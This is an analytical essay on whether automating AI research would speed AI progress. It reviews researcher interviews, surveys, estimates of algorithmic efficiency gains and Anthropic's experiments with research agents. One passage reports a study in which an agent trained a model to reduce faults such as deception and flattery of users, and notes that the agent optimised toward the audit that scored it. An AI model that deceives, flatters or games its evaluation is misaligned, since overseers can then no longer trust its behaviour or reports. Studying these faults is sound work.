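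Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with lab researchers about full automation. In March 2024, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies what would happen if 30 digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, giving the company 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra chips to run the copies.

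| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Gain in experiment speed from better design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast at first, 3 times over the long run | 15% |
| 2 | About 3 times | Some, but less than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 10 times at first, about 3 times later | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 3 times at first, 5 to 10 times later | 10% to 15% |

Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. The interviewers summarise the estimated speedups as 2 to 20 times, which is small for a 900-fold increase in labour. In the production function from the previous section, with compute and labour weighted equally, 900 times the labour yields twice the output if σ is 0.5 and 20 times the output if σ is about 0.93. The whole range therefore implies that compute and labour are complements. The comparison is rough because it treats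 the pace of progress as research output and ignores the growth in compute. Crowding could also account for some of the lost speed. One researcher worried that the copies would make work for each other by reviewing each other's code.

The five also disagreed sharply about research taste. Two thought that better-designed experiments would save very little time, and one interviewee said that near-perfect choices would not be "much better than what competent researchers already do". Two others expected experiments to go at least twice as fast. The best model's 2.3-fold advantage in TasteVal supports the second pair's view, at least for small tasks. The five disagreed just as much about how much a lab could learn from smaller experiments, with estimates from 5% to tenfold. One explained that some techniques work only in larger models. For example, training on human feedback may do nothing for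 GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-4.

Leibowich and colleagues recruited from their own professional networks and say that their sample best represents researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Most of these participants, who came from the labs, still thought that a shortage of compute would hold back a fully automated company. Working at a lab, and even believing that compute drives progress, can lead a researcher to expect a slower acceleration.

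### The AAAI survey

The largest set of responses comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) questioned 475 people for a report on the future of the field, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with predictions by Amodei and by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and concluded that most academics agree with LeCun.

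That reading is plausible, but the total doesn't show how far academics and company researchers differ. If the people who answered this question had the same mix of employers as the whole sample, the 76% could mean that no corporate researcher doubted scaling and 94% of everyone else did, or that every corporate researcher doubted it, along with 70% of everyone else. Corporate research also includes many companies that don't train frontier models. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, with just over 55% answering on reasoning and 31% on robots and other embodied AI.

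AAAI's members may also be more sceptical of scaling than academics in general. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work on explicit rules and logical statements. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a question about the bitter lesson, though the match is imperfect because symbolic programs often depend on search, which Sutton recommends. Still, respondents who expect to need that much symbolic AI are unlikely to believe that larger neural networks will be enough.

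People can doubt AGI without doubting automated AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether scaling will keep delivering gains from the question of whether those gains will be sufficient for general intelligence. AAAI asked about the second. A respondent could expect scaling to produce a system that does most of a lab's engineering and still consider AGI very unlikely. The review also describes a stronger sceptical view, that current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. Anyone who holds this view should doubt that automated researchers could get past the limits of today's models, but the AAAI result doesn't show how many people hold it.

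The AAAI answers are also old for this field. AAAI published them in March 2025, before the steep rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. Better evidence would come from asking random samples of lab staff and academics, in the same words, how much of past progress they credit to compute, engineering and new ideas, but none of these studies did that.

### Other explanations for the difference

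Participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues offered explanations for the gap that don't depend on a theory of progress. Lab researchers mentioned self-selection, since "deep believers" often leave universities to join the labs. The more sceptical participants said that labs, which answer to investors, have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Fortune likewise observes that predictions of early AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware.

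Academics face their own pressure to sound cautious. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work also said that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that bringing up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". AAAI's panel traces this caution to the field's "winters", when overpromising left AI with a poor reputation. Before deep learning succeeded, even many machine learning researchers avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence", and the community learned not to speculate about the future.

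Incentives to exaggerate in public should matter less in anonymous interviews, although people can come to believe claims that benefit them. These incentives also don't explain some views. LeCun criticized scaling while he still worked at Meta, which Field and colleagues count as a frontier company. Field reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies have since signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing that research. The warning may impress investors, but the request for help in slowing down is harder to explain as salesmanship.

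The last explanation is first-hand experience. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". This is the only one of the explanations that gives outsiders a reason to trust the labs' forecasts more than the academics'.

The four former lab staff also chose to join a lab and watched the progress from inside. If self-selection or experience fully explained what current staff believe, former staff should think much like them, but their views were mixed. A current job at a lab may influence what people believe, or the people with doubts may be the ones who leave. With only four people, this is a weak test, and the pattern could also be chance. A professor from China said AI companies there are "very application oriented" and mostly want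 to make money. If that is accurate, commercial pressure alone doesn't produce the expectations common in Silicon Valley.

First-hand experience is also better evidence of how fast AI has improved than of why. Lab researchers saw clusters grow and methods change over the same years, so they can't tell from memory how much each contributed.

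## How much of past progress came from better algorithms, and from which ones

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger clusters by comparing hundreds of published models and by retraining models with older methods. Both kinds of study express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new one. If the old method needs 8 × 10^19 arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss and the new method needs 2 × 10^19, the gain is 4.

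The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. If the old method with compute C reaches the same loss as the new method with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at C. If f(C) changes with C, the improvement is a scale-dependent gain, and any single number is right for only one size of run. The best-known estimate assumes that f(C) is constant, so that one number describes the improvement for runs of every size.

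### An estimate from published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for 231 models, dating from 2012 onwards, on two standard bodies of text: Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. For each model they recorded the loss, the number of parameters N, the amount of training text D and the publication date. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

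L = A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

Here Y is the number of years since a reference date, a and b are the yearly growth rates of efficiency, and A, B, α and β are constants. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one with the same N and D, the fit attributes the difference to a and b. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so compute efficiency grows at the rate a + b.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred version of their model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient. This is an extrapolation, and they point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

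Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the compute labs used also grew about ten-million-fold over the period. Gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so researchers usually divide the credit by counting doublings, which is equivalent to taking logarithms. The 22,000-fold gain from algorithms is 14.4 doublings and the ten-million-fold gain from compute is 23.3, so algorithms account for 38% of the total. With the million-fold increase in compute that Ho and colleagues used, the share is 42%.

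### Why the share is fragile

The statistical uncertainty alone allows very different answers. At 14.3 months per halving, algorithms yield a gain of about 230-fold over the same period instead of 22,000-fold, and at 4.5 months they yield more than 30-million-fold. Compared on a log scale with a ten-million-fold rise in compute, algorithms would account for 25% of the total gain at the slower rate and 52% at the faster one.

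The share credited to algorithms also depends on how the credit is divided. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, which average how much each factor improves the predicted result over every possible order of adding the factors. By that method, algorithms account for only 5% to 40% of the improvement, and their share falls over time. It is 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, and 13% between an early Transformer and Gopher in 2021. They think the share fell mainly because compute grew faster, since they found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed.

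Labs may also choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias estimates of algorithmic progress in either direction. If the labs with the best methods also gather the most data, some of the improvement from their methods is attributed to the data, and the estimate is too low. If labs with excellent methods use less data because they can succeed without more, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when good methods went with large datasets, and at 93% when they went with small ones.

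Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. β is around 0.37 in controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, but around 0.04 in their fit. The yearly rate of progress in using data is a ratio with β in the denominator, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes the rate about nine times smaller. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

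Gundlach and colleagues summarise the correction as a reduction of about an order of magnitude. Whitfill's factor of nine applies to the yearly rate, so compounding the reduced rate over the whole period gives a total gain of only the ninth root of 22,000, or about 3. It is easy to misread the factor as applying to the total, which would leave a gain of about 2,400. A threefold gain in almost a decade is very hard to believe, because the Transformer alone gave a larger gain in experiments. The full correction is therefore probably too strong, at least if it is extended from data to model size as well. But we can't determine from observational data how much weaker it should be.

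### Faster estimates, and the difference between catching up and advancing

Later studies have found higher rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. Such a score also reflects training after the pre-training phase, which loss on Wikipedia text does not. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

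where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with members of different sizes trained by the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

This number is even less certain than the earlier one. It depends on an exponent with k in the denominator, so a small change in the estimate of k changes the result a lot. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a gain of 4 times a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range of estimates is 1 to 50. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, estimated 16 to 60 times a year.

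Rates this high mostly measure catching up, which means matching an earlier model's performance with less compute. Advancing the frontier means getting more out of the largest budget a lab can afford. If every improvement helped equally at every scale, the two rates would be equal, since a method that let a lab match last year's model with a sixth of the compute would also make this year's largest run as effective as one with six times the compute. The rates can differ for at least two reasons. An improvement may work better at one scale than another, and a lab that is catching up can learn from the model it is chasing.

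Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is the clearest case of the latter. It lets a small model provide an ability cheaply, but only after someone has built a stronger model that has it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of given quality. The essay also warns against treating the agreement among several published rates of three to four times a year as confirmation, because some of them describe the cost of training and another describes the cost of use. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate leaves out distilled models, so distillation should not be the reason it is high.

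The estimated rate of progress also depends on the level of performance chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how fast the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition fell. It halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%, which was close to the best models of the time. These rates amount to a threefold gain per year at 60% and a gain of more than 200,000-fold per year at 88%. The second figure is not credible as a long-run rate. Presumably the first models to reach a new level use much more compute than they need, and the waste disappears quickly.

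### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues tested the methods directly instead of inferring progress from dates. In experiments called ablations, they took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern choice | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
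|---|---|---|
| Normalising values before each block of the network | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

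Gundlach and colleagues found that no single change doubled efficiency, and that combining the changes gave a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would predict. They built a "Retro" Transformer with the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of 2017. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

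They suggest that the parts of a design fit each other, so an old part does more damage in a modern network than it did in its original one, like a Model T engine in a modern car. The size of the overlap is uncertain, since measuring the gains from individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes 1.33 to 2.7 and 7.9 to 5.9, but every version is smaller than the product.

This matters for a lab that expects AI agents to find many improvements. If their effects multiplied, a hundred changes that each raise efficiency by 2% would make training 7.2 times as efficient. If they overlapped as much as the changes in these two comparisons did, training would be between 1.6 and 3.8 times as efficient.

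Some innovations are hard to test in a network this small, so Gundlach and colleagues used other people's results for those: a gain of about 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, at most 3 times for better data, and about 1.6 times for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying all the gains together gives a total of about 76 times. The total from published results, 22,000 times, is about 290 times as large.

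### Two gains that grow with scale

To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained each kind of network at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. Reducible loss fell with compute raised to the power −0.093 for the modern Transformer, −0.089 for the Retro Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts reducible loss by 19% for the modern Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. At equal loss, the fitted curves imply that the modern Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

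The small improvements since 2017 barely changed the exponent. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, they would give roughly a twofold gain at 2023 compute levels, which is very small compared with the gain from the Transformer.

The other scale-dependent gain came from the Chinchilla rebalancing, when labs stopped following Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour model size over training text. Gundlach and colleagues trained no new models to measure this gain. They assumed the Chinchilla scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute a lab would waste by following the older advice. The table gives the gains that their fitted formulas imply.

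| Training compute (operations) | Modern Transformer over LSTM | Chinchilla allocation over Kaplan's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 26 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3.4 |

In 2023 a typical notable model used about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. In the reconstruction, the gain at that scale is 352-fold from switching from LSTMs to Transformers trained as Kaplan advised, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rebalancing, and 2.6-fold from everything else, including mixture-of-experts. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a log scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain and the rebalancing for 16%.

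The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Data and tokenisers, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of the reconstruction as too uncertain, could account for most of the gap. But even if small fixes accounted for all of it, the two large changes would still make up 72% of the gain on a log scale.

### Progress without new inventions

Some algorithms give a larger efficiency gain at larger scale, so the gain keeps growing after they are invented as labs use more compute. On fitted curves, the Transformer is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels and about 360 times as efficient at 2023 levels. A study that compares models by date will record almost a fivefold improvement in algorithms over those six years, even though labs only had to train larger Transformers to get it.

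The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary Transformers is evidence of whether today's researchers are improving on today's methods.

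Forecasts often ignore that some algorithmic improvements vary with scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, combines algorithms and hardware into one quantity called effective compute, which can't capture this variation, according to its documentation. Cunningham and colleagues make the same simplification in their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year.

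They read Gundlach and colleagues' work as implying gains of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. If the other terms stay the same, these rates raise the threshold to about 18% and 42%, respectively. The 42% figure is too pessimistic for a lab that keeps large clusters, but if the lab's compute stopped growing, some of the 2.5-fold gain would also disappear.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

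These estimates all rest on very small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. With 40 tokens of training text per parameter, the largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves to about 60,000 times as much compute. A small error in the difference between the exponents therefore becomes a large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed this difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The upper end exceeds the 22,000 they set out to explain. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain across this range.

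Careful tuning could also narrow the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens for every model. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind on the later tokens of a long passage, so longer passages might have favoured the Transformer more.

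Independent estimates at moderate scales offer some support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed that some advances depend on compute and others don't. According to Gundlach and colleagues, that paper put the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a factor of 20 to 50 for runs of around 10^19 operations. The fitted curves give about 49 at that size, near the top of the range. Sanderson and colleagues also found only modest gains from single components, such as a factor of 1.7 for rotary encoding, compared with 1.44 in the later ablation.

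Ho and colleagues' statistical fit gave the Transformer a gain of only 7.2x, with an interval from 3.3x to 45.7x. They assumed that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so their fit couldn't have detected a difference in exponents. They also tested versions of the model in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted about as well as their preferred version. The published results are therefore compatible with gains that depend on scale, but don't clearly show such gains.

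The estimate for the rebalancing is weaker than the one for the Transformer because it assumes that labs followed Kaplan's 2020 advice until 2022 and then switched. For many models, nobody outside the lab knows how the developers chose the size. Part of the gain also came from correcting that mistaken advice, so a field that had never adopted it would have gained less.

Finally, the reconstruction covers only pre-training and stops in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models use much more computation for each answer. That gain, which the 3,360 figure excludes, is larger than the combined contribution of the Chinchilla rebalancing and all the smaller changes in the reconstruction.

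### Data as a hidden part of algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues' method can't distinguish a better algorithm from better training text. If a lab removes low-quality text from its data and the loss falls, the method counts this as an improvement in efficiency. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for whatever progress compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that most of the gains might come from data quality, and that many might come from a few scale-dependent changes.

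Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose representative open recipes for building a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and representative public collections of text, both spanning 2019 to 2025. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest was UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection from which a trained classifier had removed text unlikely to help a model. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of these recipes and collections, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

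At 10^19 operations, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave 3.7. Together they raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, which is less than the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give. The gains from data and models therefore seem to overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the gains from components.

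The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter most when a model is small and has little capacity to waste. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a lab training a large model has to repeat the same passages many times, which works worse than using more text of lower quality. Patel and Han's benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in English, so they barely measure the benefit of including more code or scientific papers.

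If data did matter this much, that supports the scaling-centred view, because filtering text and checking the effect on a small model takes many experiments but few original ideas. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said automated researchers could simply test many such improvements by training models on different data. The supply of text is a separate limit. Most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web archive, and a lab can't keep finding better parts of it forever.

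### The NanoGPT speedrun

The reconstruction attributes little of the progress to small fixes to the model itself, but a public contest shows that such fixes can add up to a large gain at one scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. They publish their code, so each record builds on the previous ones. The training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes by January 2025. This 15-fold improvement came from many successive changes, most of them modest. It is about twice the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the full move from the LSTM to the modern Transformer at small scale.

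The two results measure different things, which explains some of the disagreement. The contest is scored in minutes, so an entrant can win by making the chips work faster, for instance with less precise arithmetic, without reducing the number of operations. Compute-equivalent gains exclude such speedups. Entrants also tune everything to one model size and one target, while a lab needs settings that work for a run thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few well-known components, so they could have missed many little-known ones.

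At least one method from the contest did carry over to large models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, an optimiser that became known through the speedrun. Experiments at a single small scale can therefore find improvements that are useful in frontier models, though the list of speedrun records doesn't show how often this happens.

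Cunningham and colleagues' longer record supports the same conclusion. They report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, and credit this to algorithmic progress. Because the target stayed the same, the growth of the largest models can't have inflated this figure as it inflates comparisons with the LSTM. Yet Patel and Han found an improvement of only 1.57-fold a year over nearly the same period. Their runs were small, and they counted operations instead of time, but these differences may not explain the whole gap, so the pace of improvement at a fixed scale remains unsettled.

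### What each view can claim

Combining the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain from better algorithms with the ten-million-fold growth in compute gives a rough breakdown of pre-training progress up to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 66% of the progress, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing for 30%, and all other algorithmic changes for 4%.

The 30% figure is evidence against Clark's claim that progress is mostly incremental. By these figures, two changes five years apart improved efficiency several times as much as all the routine algorithmic improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. People who think progress depends on new ideas can also point out that the larger of the two changes was a new architecture, and that years of refining LSTMs might never have led to it.

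The rebalancing fits their account less well. AI agents could now run the experiments behind it, but the original step was deciding to question a rule that had caused no visible failure.

The 66% understates the importance of compute, because much of the algorithmic gain also depended on scale. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the same fitted curves imply that the Transformer's advantage would be 26-fold and the rebalancing would give almost no gain. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and that labs with small budgets have gained much less from new algorithms than the largest labs have. They estimate that at 10^16 operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give.

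Some of the 66% also came from engineering, which these studies count as growth in compute. Ten million times the compute is of little use if training collapses halfway or the chips sit idle waiting for data. Patel and Han argue that work on models mattered mainly because it prevented unstable training and memory shortages as runs grew. FlashAttention, for example, computes the same result as ordinary attention in less time, so its compute-equivalent gain is by definition 1, meaning no gain. Methods for dividing one model among thousands of chips also get no credit, although no frontier lab could train without them.

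Nobody has measured how much of the growth in compute required such engineering, so we can't tell from the 66% whether engineering or spending mattered more. The figure does suggest that automated engineers would contribute most while clusters are growing, because every larger run brings new failures to repair. With a fixed number of chips, they would have to rely more on improving data and algorithms.

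Those improvements would have to show up in experiments small enough for the lab to run. The Transformer's advantage would have, since on the fitted curves it was already about seven times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^16 operations. The benefit of the Chinchilla rebalancing would probably have been missed. It saved less than a fifth of the compute at 10^20 operations, and a lab comparing it with the earlier recipe at 10^18 could have mistaken the difference for noise.

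## What has happened where engineering is already largely automated

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's production code, so the company has come close to testing the argument from engineering. If engineering makes up most of AI research, models this good at programming should also do good research, and Anthropic's models should be improving much faster than when people wrote the code. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. But outside researchers have also tested agents on unpublished research questions, and in November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic's pace that changes what the earlier figures suggested.

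### Problems with a fixed score

Models do best at research when someone else has chosen the goal and the way to measure it. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold gain in real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has. A lab's main training code has much less, since experts have already spent years on it.

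Agents did worse on PostTrainBench, which gives them a fixed amount of time to train small language models for question-answering tests. The best agents' models scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for models tuned by people, who presumably had much longer.

In a later experiment, an agent came closer to the human result on a much larger model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent had to reduce ten faults at once, including deception and flattery of the user. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after the company's full training, scored 72%. The agent used about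 2,400 examples, while the open Tülu 3 recipe used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Sonnet 5 improved a stronger model than itself, but it was working towards the audit that measured its success, while Anthropic's training has many other aims.

The same paper compares agents' ideas with people's. Teams of five agents, running on Opus 4.8, searched for ways to reduce one fault at a time in small open models, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each attempt. Twenty-eight safety researchers, all of whom had published on at least one of the faults, spent up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the people tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result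 is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck.

A second comparison in the paper is more informative about research taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. If a lack of human research taste were holding the agents back, the first group should have done better. However, every run began with a survey of the research literature, so all the agents were drawing on human ideas. In a single trial without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% with it.

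The agents' ideas also varied little, but this didn't matter much. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own less flattering answers. Chen and colleagues then made some agents submit only ideas that an AI judge considered novel. The winning ideas became more novel than the human ones and scored at least as well on the tests the agents were optimising. On a separate audit, one did much better than the usual approach and the other did worse.

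In all this work, people picked the faults and the tests. The same was true of the weak-to-strong project, in which Claude agents recovered 97% of the performance gap and two human researchers recovered 23%.

### The next step in an investigation

Research also involves many small decisions that nobody scores, and Anthropic has tried to measure how well models make them. It collected 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code, its programming agent, to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each of these moments, the researcher took a detour. Anthropic then showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. This judge preferred the suggestion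 of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was about to go wrong, any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. A colleague taking a fresh look at the problem might have won as often, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a session contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win 42% overall, and less if researchers are usually on the right track.

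The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64% figure, because every model faced the same 129 moments. But to benefit from that improvement, a researcher would have to know when to take the model's advice, and the test doesn't show whether anyone can know this before the session ends.

### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* comes closest to testing whether a good engineer is a good researcher. The researchers found two papers that their human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Agents running on Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use,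 plus credits for chips. The human authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all of the engineering. They got rented machines working after repeated crashes, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts, but they didn't help with the research. Nine of the 11 team members who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

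The human authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They found a few minor results interesting but thought neither paper made real progress on its question.

Most of the mistakes came from poor research taste. Both agents began with hypotheses similar to the human authors', but tested them on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, and gave up on them when the results disappointed. They made the mistake Sutskever described, trusting a failed experiment too readily. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later raised, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to change the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

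GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways when the team gave it one of the questions.

The same model, Opus 4.8, beat the 28 safety researchers. The two studies used different agent software and different problems, but the contrast suggests that much of the difference in results came from having a score to improve. A score lets an agent recover from a poor choice by trying again, without having to recognise for itself that the choice was poor.

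The evidence covers only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. The length of the work could also explain some of the failure. Clark cites METR's estimate that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, could handle tasks that take a person about 12 hours, whereas the human authors had spent months on their questions. Agents that can work reliably on longer projects might do better even if their taste doesn't improve.

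The researchers also don't know how much of the work at a frontier lab resembles these questions. If Clark is right that labs mostly scale things up and fix them, agents that fail this test could still do most of a lab's work.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has tried to measure the share of its own research that Claude can handle. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work logs, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude examined how staff do each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated how much of it AI does. The ratings use an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement).

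At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached this level in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts of the work under close direction, and none was at level 5.

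The obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own help. An outsider would want to see people rate a sample of the same tasks without knowing Claude's ratings. Also, the share of work above a threshold can rise suddenly even when the help improves gradually. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the company's work to level 4 or higher.

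The share doesn't measure how much faster research goes either. By Amdahl's law, if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also saves time on level 3 tasks, or smaller, because supervising level 4 tasks takes time.

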